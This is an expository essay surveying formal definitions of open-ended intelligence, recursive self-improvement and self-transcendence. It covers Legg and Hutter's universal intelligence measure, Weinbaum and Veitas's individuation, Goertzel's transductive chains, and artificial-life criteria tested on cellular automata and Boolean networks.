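# Formal Definitions of Open-Ended Intelligence and Self-Transcendence in Self-Improving Systems

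## What "open-ended" and "self-improving" mean

Open-ended intelligence is intelligence that keeps developing, with no fixed final goal and no final form. Researchers in artificial intelligence, artificial life and philosophy use the idea when they ask whether a machine could keep improving itself, or building successors, without reaching an end. A related term, self-transcendence, means a system's change into something broader that its earlier self could not have understood or predicted. Researchers have tried to state exactly what conditions a system must meet to fit these terms, and their answers differ considerably.

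An optimising compiler translates human-written code into code a machine can run, and makes the translated code faster. Its author can run it on its own source code to speed up the compiler itself. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives illustrative gains of perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. The test (speed) stays the same throughout, and so does the set of optimising techniques, which the faster compiler only applies more quickly.

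A program could also be allowed to rewrite the test and its own method of looking for improvements. It might stop measuring speed and score itself on memory use, or on some task its author never thought of. It might discard its tricks and write a new procedure for finding tricks. Nothing obvious forces this program to stop, but it is hard to say whether version 50 is better than version 1, because they score themselves on different things.

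### Four ideas that often run together

Self-modification is the least demanding of the four. A program modifies itself when it changes its own code, whether or not the change is an improvement. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite themselves with each copy to evade detection but otherwise behave as before. Usage varies a little. Goertzel (2002), in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, is mostly interested in self-modification that makes a system more intelligent, which overlaps with the next idea.

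Whether a system has improved itself depends on the standard used to judge it. For a program with one job, the standard is easy to find, since a better version does the job faster or with fewer errors. For general-purpose software, as Yampolskiy points out, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, which leaves it unclear whether the new version is an improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes the standard in its definition. A system improves itself when it helps produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, with "better" defined by an evaluator. The evaluator may be a proof checker, a set of software tests, a second AI model acting as judge, or a person.

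Recursive self-improvement also requires that the system "gets better at getting better," in Yampolskiy's phrase, so each new version must be better than the original at producing later versions. Designing a faster kind of memory could qualify, but buying more memory does not, because it leaves the system no better at improving itself. The self-applied compiler does not qualify either, despite the loop, and in 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that did.

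Recursive self-improvement and open-endedness can each occur without the other, so Yampolskiy seems too quick to treat open-endedness as following from recursive self-improvement. A system that gets better and better at improving its score on a test with a maximum of 100 will reach 100 sooner than an ordinary self-improver, and then it will stop improving. Nor does open-endedness require a system to redesign its own method of improvement. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) counts biological evolution as open-ended, and evolution has relied on much the same mutation and selection for a very long time. Evidence for one property is therefore at best weak evidence for the other.

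The main distinction in the survey by Chen and colleagues is between bounded and open-ended self-improvement. **Bounded self-refinement**, as in the case of the compiler, improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. The process converges, and outsiders can measure its progress. **Open-ended recursive self-improvement**, as in the case of the program that rewrites its own test, changes the system along with the criteria or mechanism of improvement. It has no fixed external anchor, and in principle it diverges.

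Nearly all of the surveyed papers, which date from 2024 to 2026, study bounded self-refinement. Typically an automatic signal drives the improvement and a person audits the results. Few papers describe systems that validate and apply their own changes without human review. Chen and colleagues think the most consequential of these is a system that also rewrites its own definition of "better". They acknowledge that their count misses work the leading AI companies have not published.

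A program that keeps the same test forever but rewrites all of its machinery for improvement fits this division badly. Yampolskiy's recursive self-improver is an example, since he describes it as building a different system that is better at achieving the *same* goals. It is fully recursive by his definition, although it still has an anchor by the survey's. People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore be using different definitions.

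The statistician I. J. Good made the subject famous with an argument that predates these distinctions, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

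The argument does not establish how large each step would be, or whether the steps would shrink as the compiler's did. It also depends heavily on the word "better", which must have a meaning that applies to a machine, its successor, and a successor many generations later.

### Intelligence as the achievement of goals

The most influential attempts to supply that meaning define intelligence by success at goals. Goertzel's version, which he first gave in 1993, is "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment". Other things equal, a system is more intelligent if the goals it can achieve have greater total complexity, or if it can achieve them in more complex environments. Goertzel thought one could turn this into equations, but only by making a number of arbitrary decisions.

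In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They picked out three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some objective, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different objectives and environments. They combined these features in their own definition, which says that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

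The formal version appears in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of the paper's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, sees the result, and earns a reward if the guess was right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this format, because whoever specifies the environment also specifies what earns reward.

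The measure itself is a single line:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action from the history so far, and a human can be an agent too. μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so the rewards in an endless game must get smaller and smaller. V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Σ means adding up the results over every environment in E, and Υ (capital upsilon) is the agent's final score.

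Each environment's weight is 2 to the power −K(μ), where K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that specifies the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to specify has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Because the set of environments E is infinite, the weights cannot all be equal. Legg and Hutter chose theirs to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, but a certain fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next. An agent that predicts with such polynomials will do badly in the simple environments, which carry most of the weight.

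Some of the resulting rankings are surprising. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess takes a fairly long program to specify and so carries little weight, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in any other environment. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded after which observations scores higher. No agent can score higher than AIXI, a theoretical agent.

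The measure can partly describe a system that remakes itself. It puts version 1 and version 50 on the same scale, which was difficult for the program that rewrites its own test, but it does so by keeping the goal fixed. Legg and Hutter concede that their agent's goal is in a sense fixed, since it always seeks reward, and reply that this is a minor limitation because reward can come from anything. That reply works better for an agent that faces many tasks than for one whose goal changes. A successor that came to care about something other than reward would get a low score, whatever else it had become. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object more broadly that the agent, the environment and the goal must all be in place before scoring starts, so the definition leaves out the process that produced them.

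### Complexity, halting and incompleteness

The K in the formula is **Kolmogorov complexity**, which Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic information theory* defines as the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string on some fixed reference computer. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because the program can just be "print 0 a million times". A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

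There are 2 to the power 1,000,000 possible records. The programs more than 20 bits shorter than the record number fewer than a millionth of that, and each prints at most one record, so fewer than one record in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits. The choice of reference computer hardly matters, since a program of fixed length lets one machine imitate another. The coin flips are about as complex as a string of that length can be, but there is nothing in them to learn. A definition of open-endedness that required only growing complexity would therefore count noise as open-ended.

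No program can compute K for every string. To find the shortest program that prints a string, one would have to run all the shorter candidates and see what they print, but some of them run forever. Determining which ones do is the **halting problem**. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* gives the example of a program that searches systematically for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one. For more than three centuries, no mathematician could say whether that program would stop. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that it never does.

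Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. If one existed, it could be used to write a program D that reads the text of any program and halts exactly when that program, run on its own text, would *not* halt. Run on its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is impossible, so no such method exists. Particular cases can still have answers, as the Fermat program did, and K can still be approximated, though not computed exactly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) counts this incomputability as a major limitation of universal intelligence, which inherits it from K. Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, and that practical tests can approximate it.

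**Gödel's incompleteness theorems** set a similar limit on proof. They apply to formal systems, which are sets of axioms and inference rules explicit enough for a machine to check every step. By the first theorem, any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor refute. Gödel showed how to construct one, a sentence about numbers that amounts to "this system does not prove this sentence". If the system proved it, the sentence would be false. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot prove the sentence. That makes the sentence true, so the system cannot refute it either. By the second theorem, such a system cannot prove its own consistency. This matters for any design, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

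Logicians call such a sentence undecidable. They also use the word for a question, like the halting question, that no single program answers in every case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a statement is unprovable only relative to a particular system, since adding it as an axiom makes it trivially provable. The first theorem therefore does not show that some truths are beyond all proof, though people often read it that way. The system with the added axiom has an undecidable sentence of its own, as does every further extension whose axioms a machine can still recognise. The theorem does not apply to theories that are too weak, such as the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. Writers about open-ended intelligence disagree on whether this endless supply of undecidable sentences gives a thinking system room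 to grow or only marks the limits of what it can prove.

### The rival definitions

Four definitions of open-endedness depart from the goal-based picture, and each applies the term to a different kind of thing. For Weinbaum and Veitas, it is the process by which agents, their boundaries and their goals take shape, which they call individuation. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, apply it to the path followed by one part of a larger system. That path must not repeat within the time in which an isolated counterpart would have to, and it must not match any path such a counterpart could take. Hughes and colleagues apply it to the sequence of things a system produces. An observer must find the sequence ever harder to predict from any fixed point, but easier to predict after seeing more of its history. Hegelich,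 Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, define an architecture that keeps rebuilding both its goals and the framework in which it represents the world. Each rebuilding lets it express more but also leaves it with new ambiguities to resolve.

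## Open-ended intelligence as a system that keeps and remakes itself

David Weinbaum (also known as Weaver) and Viktoras Veitas developed their account of open-ended intelligence at the Global Brain Institute of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Ben Goertzel brought it closer to a formal definition. All three accept that goal-based definitions such as Legg and Hutter's describe a real kind of intelligence, but they object that these definitions begin too late, when an agent with goals already exists.

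### Where goals come from

Weinbaum and Veitas argue that fixing the agent, the environment and the goal in advance leaves out cases where goals form during the interaction. For example, two strangers might start dealing with each other when they have only a vague idea of what either wants. Neither can treat the other as an environment with a settled rule, because the rule is still forming.

Weinbaum and Veitas call it absurd to give an agent a goal so general that it covers every other goal, since whatever the agent did to serve some of those goals would work against the rest. An agent needs particular goals, and settling on them takes a kind of intelligence that the standard definition does not measure. In their view, general intelligence starts with forming problems and only later moves on to solving them. A defender of the standard view can answer that a good reward-seeker also finds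 problems nobody set for it and forms subgoals along the way, which leaves only the top-level goal in dispute.

Weinbaum and Veitas's main example is evolution, which they think deserves the name "general intelligence" more than anything else does. Nobody stated in advance the problem that an eye seems to solve, and we can describe that problem only by looking at the organisms that solved it. In the abstract of his 2018 doctoral thesis, Weinbaum describes this kind of intelligence as "neither purposeful or predictive but rather experimental and productive".

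### How an agent takes shape

The main philosophical source is Gilbert Simondon, a twentieth-century French philosopher. Simondon started from the process of individuation, whereas Western philosophy since Aristotle had mostly started from individual things and asked how one turns into another. He treated each individual as a relatively stable phase of individuation, with leftover tensions that can drive further change. *Synthetic Cognitive Development* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2014) borrows his simplest illustration, a crystal growing from a seed in a saturated solution. Each layer of molecules serves as the template for the next, a kind of growth Simondon called transduction.

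Simondon also borrowed the term "metastable" from physics, where it describes a system that rests in one of several dips in an energy landscape and would move to another if pushed hard enough. In his version, the landscape changes shape as the system moves. Weinbaum and Veitas illustrate this with an argument between two people. If they agree on a point, it becomes common ground for what they say next. If the argument gets too heated, it breaks up. Nobody can deduce the outcome from their opening positions, because each exchange changes what the next one is about.

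Weinbaum and Veitas take an answer to an old puzzle about knowledge from Gilles Deleuze, another French philosopher. Hume derived the mind's ideas from experience. Kant replied that a mind equipped with notions such as space and time must already exist to have the experience. Deleuze proposed that the mind and the things it experiences form together, out of something that is not yet either. Weinbaum and Veitas need an idea like this because they want to explain how a knower arises without assuming one at the start.

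They call the process sense-making. It begins with a large, varied population of elements, such as neurons, people or programs. The elements need no goals, but each must be able to affect others and be affected by them. By chance, some affect each other more than they affect the rest, and that difference marks a faint boundary. The boundary would fade without a tendency to form habits, which makes past interactions more likely to recur. In brains, connections strengthen between neurons that fire together. In a crowd that speaks several languages, people drift towards those they can understand, and the crowd eventually sorts itself into groups without an organiser.

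Besides selecting which others to interact with, each element narrows its behaviour in response to the others. Weinbaum and Veitas call this mutual adjustment coordination, and it depends on feedback. If A changes B but the effects never return to A, no lasting pattern forms between them.

A well-coordinated group may reach what cognitive scientists call operational closure, where each process depends on others in the group and supports others in turn. The group now has something to preserve, so events can be good or bad for it. Its values emerge from these interactions without anyone choosing them. The group can then serve as a single element in a larger population, where the same process can repeat, and Weinbaum and Veitas see no highest level in principle.

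Weinbaum and Veitas borrow the idea of closure from cognitive scientists who treat the preservation of identity as the basic value, but they do not share that view. They argue that some kind of closure must persist, though it need not be the same closure throughout. A system can pass through a series C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, in which each member shares most of its parts with the one before. The system stays recognisable from one moment to the next but may end up radically different from how it began. They call this a fluid identity, and they think intelligence grows mainly in such systems, which are neither disordered nor rigid.

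### Putting numbers on a boundary

*Synthetic Cognitive Development* tries to say when a group of elements counts as a distinct thing. The mathematics uses entropy, H, the average number of bits it takes to report what state something is in. A switch that is on half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information of two groups, MI, is the number of bits that the state of one reveals about the state of the other:

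$$MI(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

The integration of a group X is the sum of its members' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole group. Weinbaum and Veitas divide this by the mutual information between the group and the rest of the population P, and call the result the cluster index:

$$I(X) = \sum_i H(p_i) - H(X), \qquad CI(X) = \frac{I(X)}{MI(X,\,P-X)}$$

In a population of four switches, each is on half the time. A, B and C always match, and D matches them three times out of four. Reporting A, B and C separately takes 3 bits, but 1 bit is enough for all of them, so their integration is 2. Together they share about 0.189 bits with D. Dividing their integration by this shared information gives a cluster index of about 10.6. A and B without C have an integration of 1 and share 1 bit with the other two switches, so their index is 1. Weinbaum and Veitas treat an index of 1 or less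 as no real distinctness, so the boundary falls around A, B and C. In their model, a cluster like this is the agent and everything else is its environment. Repeating the calculation at intervals would show the boundary drifting.

Three switches that always match make a dull agent, however, so there is a second measure, which the 2015 paper calls operational complexity. To compute it, one splits the group in two in every possible way, takes the average mutual information between the parts for each size of split, and adds up the averages. The intelligence at work in a population at time t is then some function of both measures:

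$$Int_t(P) = \mathcal{F}(I_t(P),\, OC_t(P))$$

Weinbaum and Veitas never specify the function. Their explanation of the second measure also does not match its formula. They say that agents acting independently have the highest operational complexity, but independent switches share no information however one splits them, so they score zero by the formula, while the three matching switches score 1 bit.

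Weinbaum and Veitas describe the formulas as simplified and preliminary. They admit that the formulas measure how strongly elements affect each other but not what the signals mean to those elements, and they are unsure whether anyone can quantify individuation in general. They also called for a working simulation. In *Synthetic Cognitive Development of decentralized self-organizing systems*, Veitas (2019) built a working simulation of a decentralised exchange whose participants coordinate through traces they leave in a shared network. The simulation implements coordination, but a system that remakes itself would need much more.

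### Goertzel's chain of systems

Goertzel restated the idea in an August 2021 blog post, *Open-Ended Motivations*, defining open-ended intelligence as roughly a system's ability to maintain itself as an individual and to turn into something that transcends its current reality, in unpredictable situations and with limited resources. He considers this closest to AI researcher Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, though Wang's definition does not include fundamental transformation. Goertzel treats goals as secondary. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which covers his AI framework, describes goals as arising occasionally from a self-organising network as it maintains and transcends itself.

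The semi-formal version starts with an observer, O, which can be a person or a program. O does not need aims or even much coherence, because it only supplies a context. O picks out a system, S(1), from everything around it, then identifies further systems, S(2), S(3) and so on, counting each as a continuation of the last. The environment of each system is all the outside systems that interact with it.

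Goertzel proposes to judge the chain by the complexity of the environment and the complexity of the system's interaction with it. He describes the second as the amount of emergent pattern between system and environment, roughly the regularities that appear in the two together but in neither alone. He reasons that a chain can continue amid this complexity only if its systems are themselves complex and intelligent.

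Goertzel, following Weinbaum, calls a series of systems a transductive chain when each system turns itself into the next with only a crude idea of what the next will be like. The scheme also allows a system to have several continuations or to continue several predecessors, in which case the chain becomes a network. It covers goal-based intelligence too, since an observer can consider only environments that give rewards and prefer the chains that collect more reward. A measure like Legg and Hutter's is then one of many that an observer could choose.

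### Scoring two invented chains

Suppose one chain consists of three versions of a weather forecasting program that differ only in small repairs. The other starts with a chess tutor, which builds a language teacher, which builds a mediator for trade disputes. O records a month of activity for each system and its surroundings. O measures the environment's complexity by the compressed size of its record, a practical stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. O measures the interaction by how much space is saved by compressing the two records together instead of separately, a rough kind of mutual information. The figures, in megabytes, are made up.

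| | S(1) | S(2) | S(3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster: environment | 90 | 90 | 90 | 270 |
| Forecaster: interaction | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Tutor chain: environment | 20 | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| Tutor chain: interaction | 5 | 20 | 40 | 65 |

An observer who adds everything up prefers the forecaster, by 300 to 185. A second observer thinks the forecaster gets too much credit for the weather, so they count only the interaction and prefer the tutor chain, by 65 to 30. A third also counts only the interaction but does not accept a mediator as a continuation of a language teacher, so the tutor chain ends at S(2) with 25 and the forecaster wins, by 30 to 25. If the third observer compares averages instead of totals, the tutor chain wins, by 12.5 to 10.

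Goertzel's sketch leaves all these choices open and has no built-in reward for change. The forecaster wins the first comparison without transcending anything, so the score leaves out self-transcendence, which is half of Goertzel's definition, unless the observer adds it as a criterion, as Goertzel allows.

Noise is a problem for this definition, as it is for any based on complexity alone. A tape recorder surrounded by random static would score well on both quantities, because its recording would contain nearly all the information in the static. Goertzel's word "pattern" presumably rules this out, but he gives no measure that separates pattern from copying.

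An observer who used the mutual information between a system and its environment for Goertzel's score would also, oddly, reward systems for becoming less distinct. The cluster index divides a system's internal integration by that same quantity, so the more information a system shares with its environment, the less distinct it becomes, unless its integration grows as fast.

### Two drives that pull apart

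Goertzel thinks this sort of conflict is central to open-ended intelligence. He defines individuation as keeping a system's boundaries and definition stable in uncertain surroundings. He combines it with self-transcendence in a single goal, G0, which is to maintain individuation and grow into something broader and incomprehensible that encompasses one's current being. A second goal, G1, is to enable G0 for all systems. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would fail both parts of G0, so Goertzel does not count it as a general intelligence.

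Goertzel calls G0 self-contradictory because stability closes off ways to change, while radical change removes any guarantee that the system will survive. Yet the drives also depend on each other, since a weak and disorganised system lacks the power to transform itself. He writes this as two implications: a strong individual leads to radical transformation, and radical transformation leads (to a degree of perhaps 0.5) to something that is not a strong individual. A system that follows them in turn alternates between long periods of consolidation and sudden bursts of change.

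In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a system accepts both "I am the same as before" and "I am not the same as before". From the first it can infer "I am the same as before, or chickens are made of mud". The second rules out the first half of that sentence, so the system can conclude that chickens are made of mud. Paraconsistent logics block this inference, so a system can accept a contradiction without having to accept every other statement.

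Goertzel explains in *Paraconsistent Interzones* that the simplest version gives each statement two numbers, one for the evidence in favour and one for the evidence against. (1, 0) is true, (0, 1) is false, (0, 0) is neither and (1, 1) is both. The claim that version 50 of a program is the same system as version 1 might get 0.7 for its unbroken line of descent and 0.8 against for its new goals and code. A single probability would put that claim near 0.5, making it look like a claim nobody knows anything about. Goertzel has the same objection to expected reward, which averages the scenarios in which an action goes well with those in which it goes badly, when the difference between them might have led the system to redefine the action.

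Goertzel acknowledges that tolerating contradictions has a drawback. Consistency helps a mind discard possibilities. With 1,000 yes-or-no questions there are 2 to the power 1,000 combinations of answers, and a mind that commits to an answer on every question keeps just one. A mind that tolerates contradictions has to keep more of them, which is a difficulty because the definition includes limited resources.

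The logic also doesn't determine which option a system should choose. In *Evolving Deeply Ethical and Joyously Conscious AGI systems*, Goertzel imagines an AI that guides the global economy. It can upgrade itself now, with a 2% risk of becoming unstable, or wait and run a comparable risk that terrorists destroy it. Paired values let the AI record the case for each option at full strength, but it still has to choose. Goertzel suggests preferring options on which its different values agree, and concedes that in a genuine dilemma there may be no such option.

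The two drives also probably do not contradict each other. Version 50 can be the same as version 1 in ancestry and different in goals, which is consistent in ordinary logic once those respects are specified. Two aims can also compete without contradiction, as safety and low weight do in car design. Goertzel's case is stronger for a system that has not changed yet. By his account, such a system cannot say in advance how its old and new selves will fit together, so it cannot specify the respects in which they will be the same or different, and holding both verdicts may be the best it can do for now.

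His recent work treats the drives more like a trade-off. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, build on an earlier framework in which individuation pushes an agent's settings towards caution and transcendence pushes them towards exploration. The framework keeps the result stable with a contraction condition:

$$d(F(x), F(y)) \le c \cdot d(x,y) + \varepsilon, \qquad c < 1$$

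Here x and y are two possible states of the agent's goals and settings, d is the distance between them, and F is one round of updating. Suppose c is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, and two copies of the agent start a distance of 1 apart and then meet the same events. They are at most 0.6 apart after one round and at most 0.4 after two, and this upper bound approaches 0.2 with further rounds, so small disturbances do not keep growing. But the condition only compares states within one fixed space, under one fixed rule. A system that became a radically different type of system would presumably need a new space or a new rule, so the mathematics so far describes individuation better than self-transcendence.

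### Sameness, capability and the limits of formal definition

Goertzel's scheme gave the third observer no way to tell whether the mediator really continued the language teacher. The fluid identities of Weinbaum and Veitas suggest a rule that neighbouring versions must share most of their parts. If each new version replaces a random tenth of the parts, only about 0.5% of the originals are left after fifty replacements, yet every pair of neighbouring versions satisfies the rule. The rule therefore permits a complete turnover as long as it is slow, but not the sudden changes that Goertzel expects, since he thinks a system may have to sacrifice its continuity to transform itself radically.

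Goertzel says such breaks are likely when a mind thinks fast relative to its memory, because it will often discard the intermediate steps of its own development. It then cannot retrace the path from its old self to its new one, even if the change was gradual. This may explain why a transformation would feel abrupt from the inside, but it does not settle whether the old system survived or died and was replaced, which can determine the whole score.

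The definition also does not require the systems in a chain to become more capable. Weinbaum and Veitas say that development generally brings an ability to make sense of more complex situations, but they allow for setbacks. Goertzel's score can rise from S(1) to S(3) even if S(3) is worse at everything S(1) could do, as a trade mediator may well be at chess. The view's supporters do not consider this a defect, because a fixed list of tasks would bring back the given goals they set out to avoid. However, the definition does not support Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which requires each machine to be a better designer than the last.

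The definition may also be too broad. Weinbaum and Veitas attribute limited intelligence to stars, rivers and wars, which are also individuals in formation. They reserve "open-ended" for processes that are still becoming intelligent, but without a working measure it is hard to tell which processes qualify.

Goertzel answers such complaints by saying that open-ended intelligence by its nature eludes any specific attempt at formalisation, although the attempts may have partial value. Weinbaum and Veitas likewise say that nobody can ever speak of the concept clearly. A reasonable argument for this view is that any measure written today uses today's concepts, and a system that transcends itself may change in ways those concepts do not capture. That is a fair reason to doubt that there will be one final measure, though Goertzel offers no proof, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the present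 measures vague. Once an observer has fixed a measure and a rule for continuation, it is definite which of two chains scores higher, and people who dislike the result can dispute the choices behind it. The zero that independent switches receive for operational complexity comes from an ordinary, fixable mismatch between a formula and its explanation, not from the concept's elusiveness.

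## Artificial life: systems whose own rules change

Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes in computers and other artificial media. Many of its researchers want simulated evolution that keeps producing new things, as evolution on Earth has. Most simulations fall well short of that, according to *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), and researchers still disagree on what would count as success. Unlike Goertzel's observer, they can record every state of a simulation and every rule it follows, so they can define open-endedness by how those states and rules change.

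### Going longer without repeating

A system with a finite number of states and a fixed rule must eventually return to an earlier state, and from there it repeats the same sequence. Adams and colleagues built their definition on this limit. They tested it on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. The rule sets each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight outputs, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Rule 30, for example, outputs 1 for the patterns 100, 011, 010 and 001, and 0 for the other four.

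A ring of four cells has 16 states, so under any fixed rule it must start repeating within 16 steps. Under Rule 30, a ring that starts at 0001 repeats after eight:

0001 → 1011 → 0010 → 0111 → 0100 → 1110 → 1000 → 1101 → 0001

An outside clock can make the ring use Rule 62 instead of Rule 30 for one step in every 12. The two rules differ only in their output for the pattern 101. If the Rule 62 step comes when the ring reaches 1011 for the second time, the next state is 0110 instead of 0010. Rule 30 then takes the ring to 1101 and back to 0001, and the 12-step sequence starts again.

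No fixed rule could send 1011 to 0010 on one lap and to 0110 on the next. The path therefore meets the condition that Adams and colleagues call innovation, which is that no isolated ring of the same size could have followed it. It fails their other condition, unbounded evolution, because it repeats within 16 steps. If the clock strikes only once in 20 steps, the ring completes two ordinary laps before the short one. The whole sequence then takes 20 steps to repeat, and the ring meets both conditions. (A long enough sequence of rules, instead of states, would also count as unbounded.)

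The definition needs both conditions because a small patch of a large automaton can run past its limit without repeating, just by receiving values across its edges. Such a patch follows one rule throughout, so it is not innovative. The definition also implies that only a part of a larger system can be open-ended, because a finite, deterministic system with nothing outside it always repeats within its limit.

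These conditions are easy to meet. The ring in the clock example meets both and then repeats the same 20 steps forever. The deterministic systems that Adams and colleagues tested must also repeat eventually. A seven-cell ring coupled to a seven-cell environment has at most about 4.2 million combinations of states and rules, and the ring counts as unbounded once it goes more than 128 steps without repeating. Adams and colleagues call their criteria minimal, and "unbounded" here means only that part of a system has gone longer without repeating than it could have alone.

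### Which ways of changing the rules work

Adams and colleagues compared three ways of changing the rule of a ring they call the organism. In the first, each of the rule's eight outputs flips with a probability of one half at every step. In the second, the organism takes its rule from an environment of eight cells, whose values become the rule's outputs. The third is state-dependent, meaning that the organism's own state helps determine its next rule. If a three-cell pattern is at least as common in the organism as in the environment, the rule's output for that pattern flips.

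They sampled many starting points for organisms of three to seven cells. The table gives the percentage of samples that met both conditions.

| Cells in organism | Random flips | Copied from environment | State-dependent, equal environment | State-dependent, environment 2.5 times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.42 | 42.47 | 0.02 | 28.14 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 11.54 | 0.38 | 9.65 |
| 5 | 2.76 | 10.43 | 3.41 | 8.64 |
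| 6 | 0.0052 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 5.82 |
| 7 | 0.00047 | 0.70 | 1.06 | 5.34 |

Copying works best in the smallest organisms but quickly becomes less effective as organism size increases. At eight cells, Adams and colleagues found no successes with copying or with random flips at this rate. State-dependent change remains much more effective at larger sizes, especially in a large environment. The researchers conclude that it is the only one of the three that scales, and note that living things work similarly, since a cell's proteins help switch its genes on and off.

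The innovation condition did little to distinguish the systems. More than 99% of the random and copying samples met it, as did 55% to 97% of the state-dependent samples with an equal environment. The comparison also does not isolate self-reference as the cause. An eight-cell environment under a fixed rule runs out of new instructions after at most 256 steps, and usually far sooner, while the state-dependent organisms could use environments of up to about 17 cells. An organism that copied its rule from eight cells of a much wider environment might also have scaled, without using its own state.

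The recurrence limit is impossible to observe in larger systems. A ring of 100 cells has about 10^30 states, and a computer running a billion steps a second would need some 40 trillion years to go through them. Adams and colleagues suggest counting how often the rule changes instead, because in their small systems this count rose almost in line with the time before repetition.

López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks*, tried another measure that works on larger systems. They simulated networks of 100 on-off nodes, a common simplified model of gene regulation, for a million steps each. Their score looks for periods in which a network settles into a repeating cycle before moving on:

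$$\Omega(T) = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_j d_j\,k_j$$

T is the number of steps observed, k is the length of a cycle, and d is the number of steps the network spends in it. Networks with fixed rules scored close to zero. Randomly flipping the rules did poorly, as it had for Adams and colleagues. Occasionally switching between two sets of rules did best in sparsely connected networks that updated all their nodes together, but its score collapsed when the wiring was uneven and the nodes updated at random times. López-Díaz and colleagues conclude that state-dependence is "necessary but not sufficient".

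The evidence for "necessary" is weak because the switches in the sparse networks came at random times, regardless of the network's state. Variety also doesn't directly raise the score under the formula. A network scores 0.01 whether it spends 1,000 steps in one cycle of ten states or 500 steps in each of two such cycles.

*Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros and Stanley, 2014) proposes four conditions. Individuals must meet some non-trivial minimum standard before they can reproduce. New kinds of individual must create new ways of meeting that standard, as trees do for the animals that live in them. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world. Finally, there must be no limit in principle on how large and complex individuals can become. In a simulated world called Chromaria, Soros and Stanley found that evolution stagnated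 when one of the conditions was not met. This is evidence that the missing condition matters in Chromaria, but it does not establish that every open-ended system needs all four.

### Changing the concepts

All the options for a ring with 256 possible rules can be listed from the start, so every rule change in the experiments of Adams and colleagues can be described as a switch from one listed rule to another. *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) therefore defines novelty by how it changes an observer's description of the system. This description consists of a model, which describes what kinds of things the system contains and how they behave, and a meta-model, which contains the concepts used to write the model, just as a map's key lists the symbols the map can use.

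Variation is change that the model already covers, such as a finch's beak getting longer or a price going up. Innovation changes the model but not the meta-model, which is the set of concepts behind the model. A new species in an ecosystem is an innovation because the observer must add it to the model but already has the concept of a species. (Adams and colleagues use "innovation" differently.) Emergence changes the meta-model. When single cells first form an organism that acts as a unit, an observer whose only concept is the cell needs a new one. Later kinds of such organisms are innovations, since the concept already exists.

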